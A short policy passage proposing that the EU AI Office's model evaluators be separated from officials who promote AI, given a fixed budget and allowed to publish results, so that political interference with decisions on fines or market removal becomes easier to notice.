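A more modest change would be to separate the AI Office's evaluators from the officials who promote AI, give them a fixed budget and let them publish their results. The Commission would still decide on fines and on removing models from the market, but it would have to explain why if it ignored its own experts. This change could begin without waiting for a new agency and would make political interference easier to notice.
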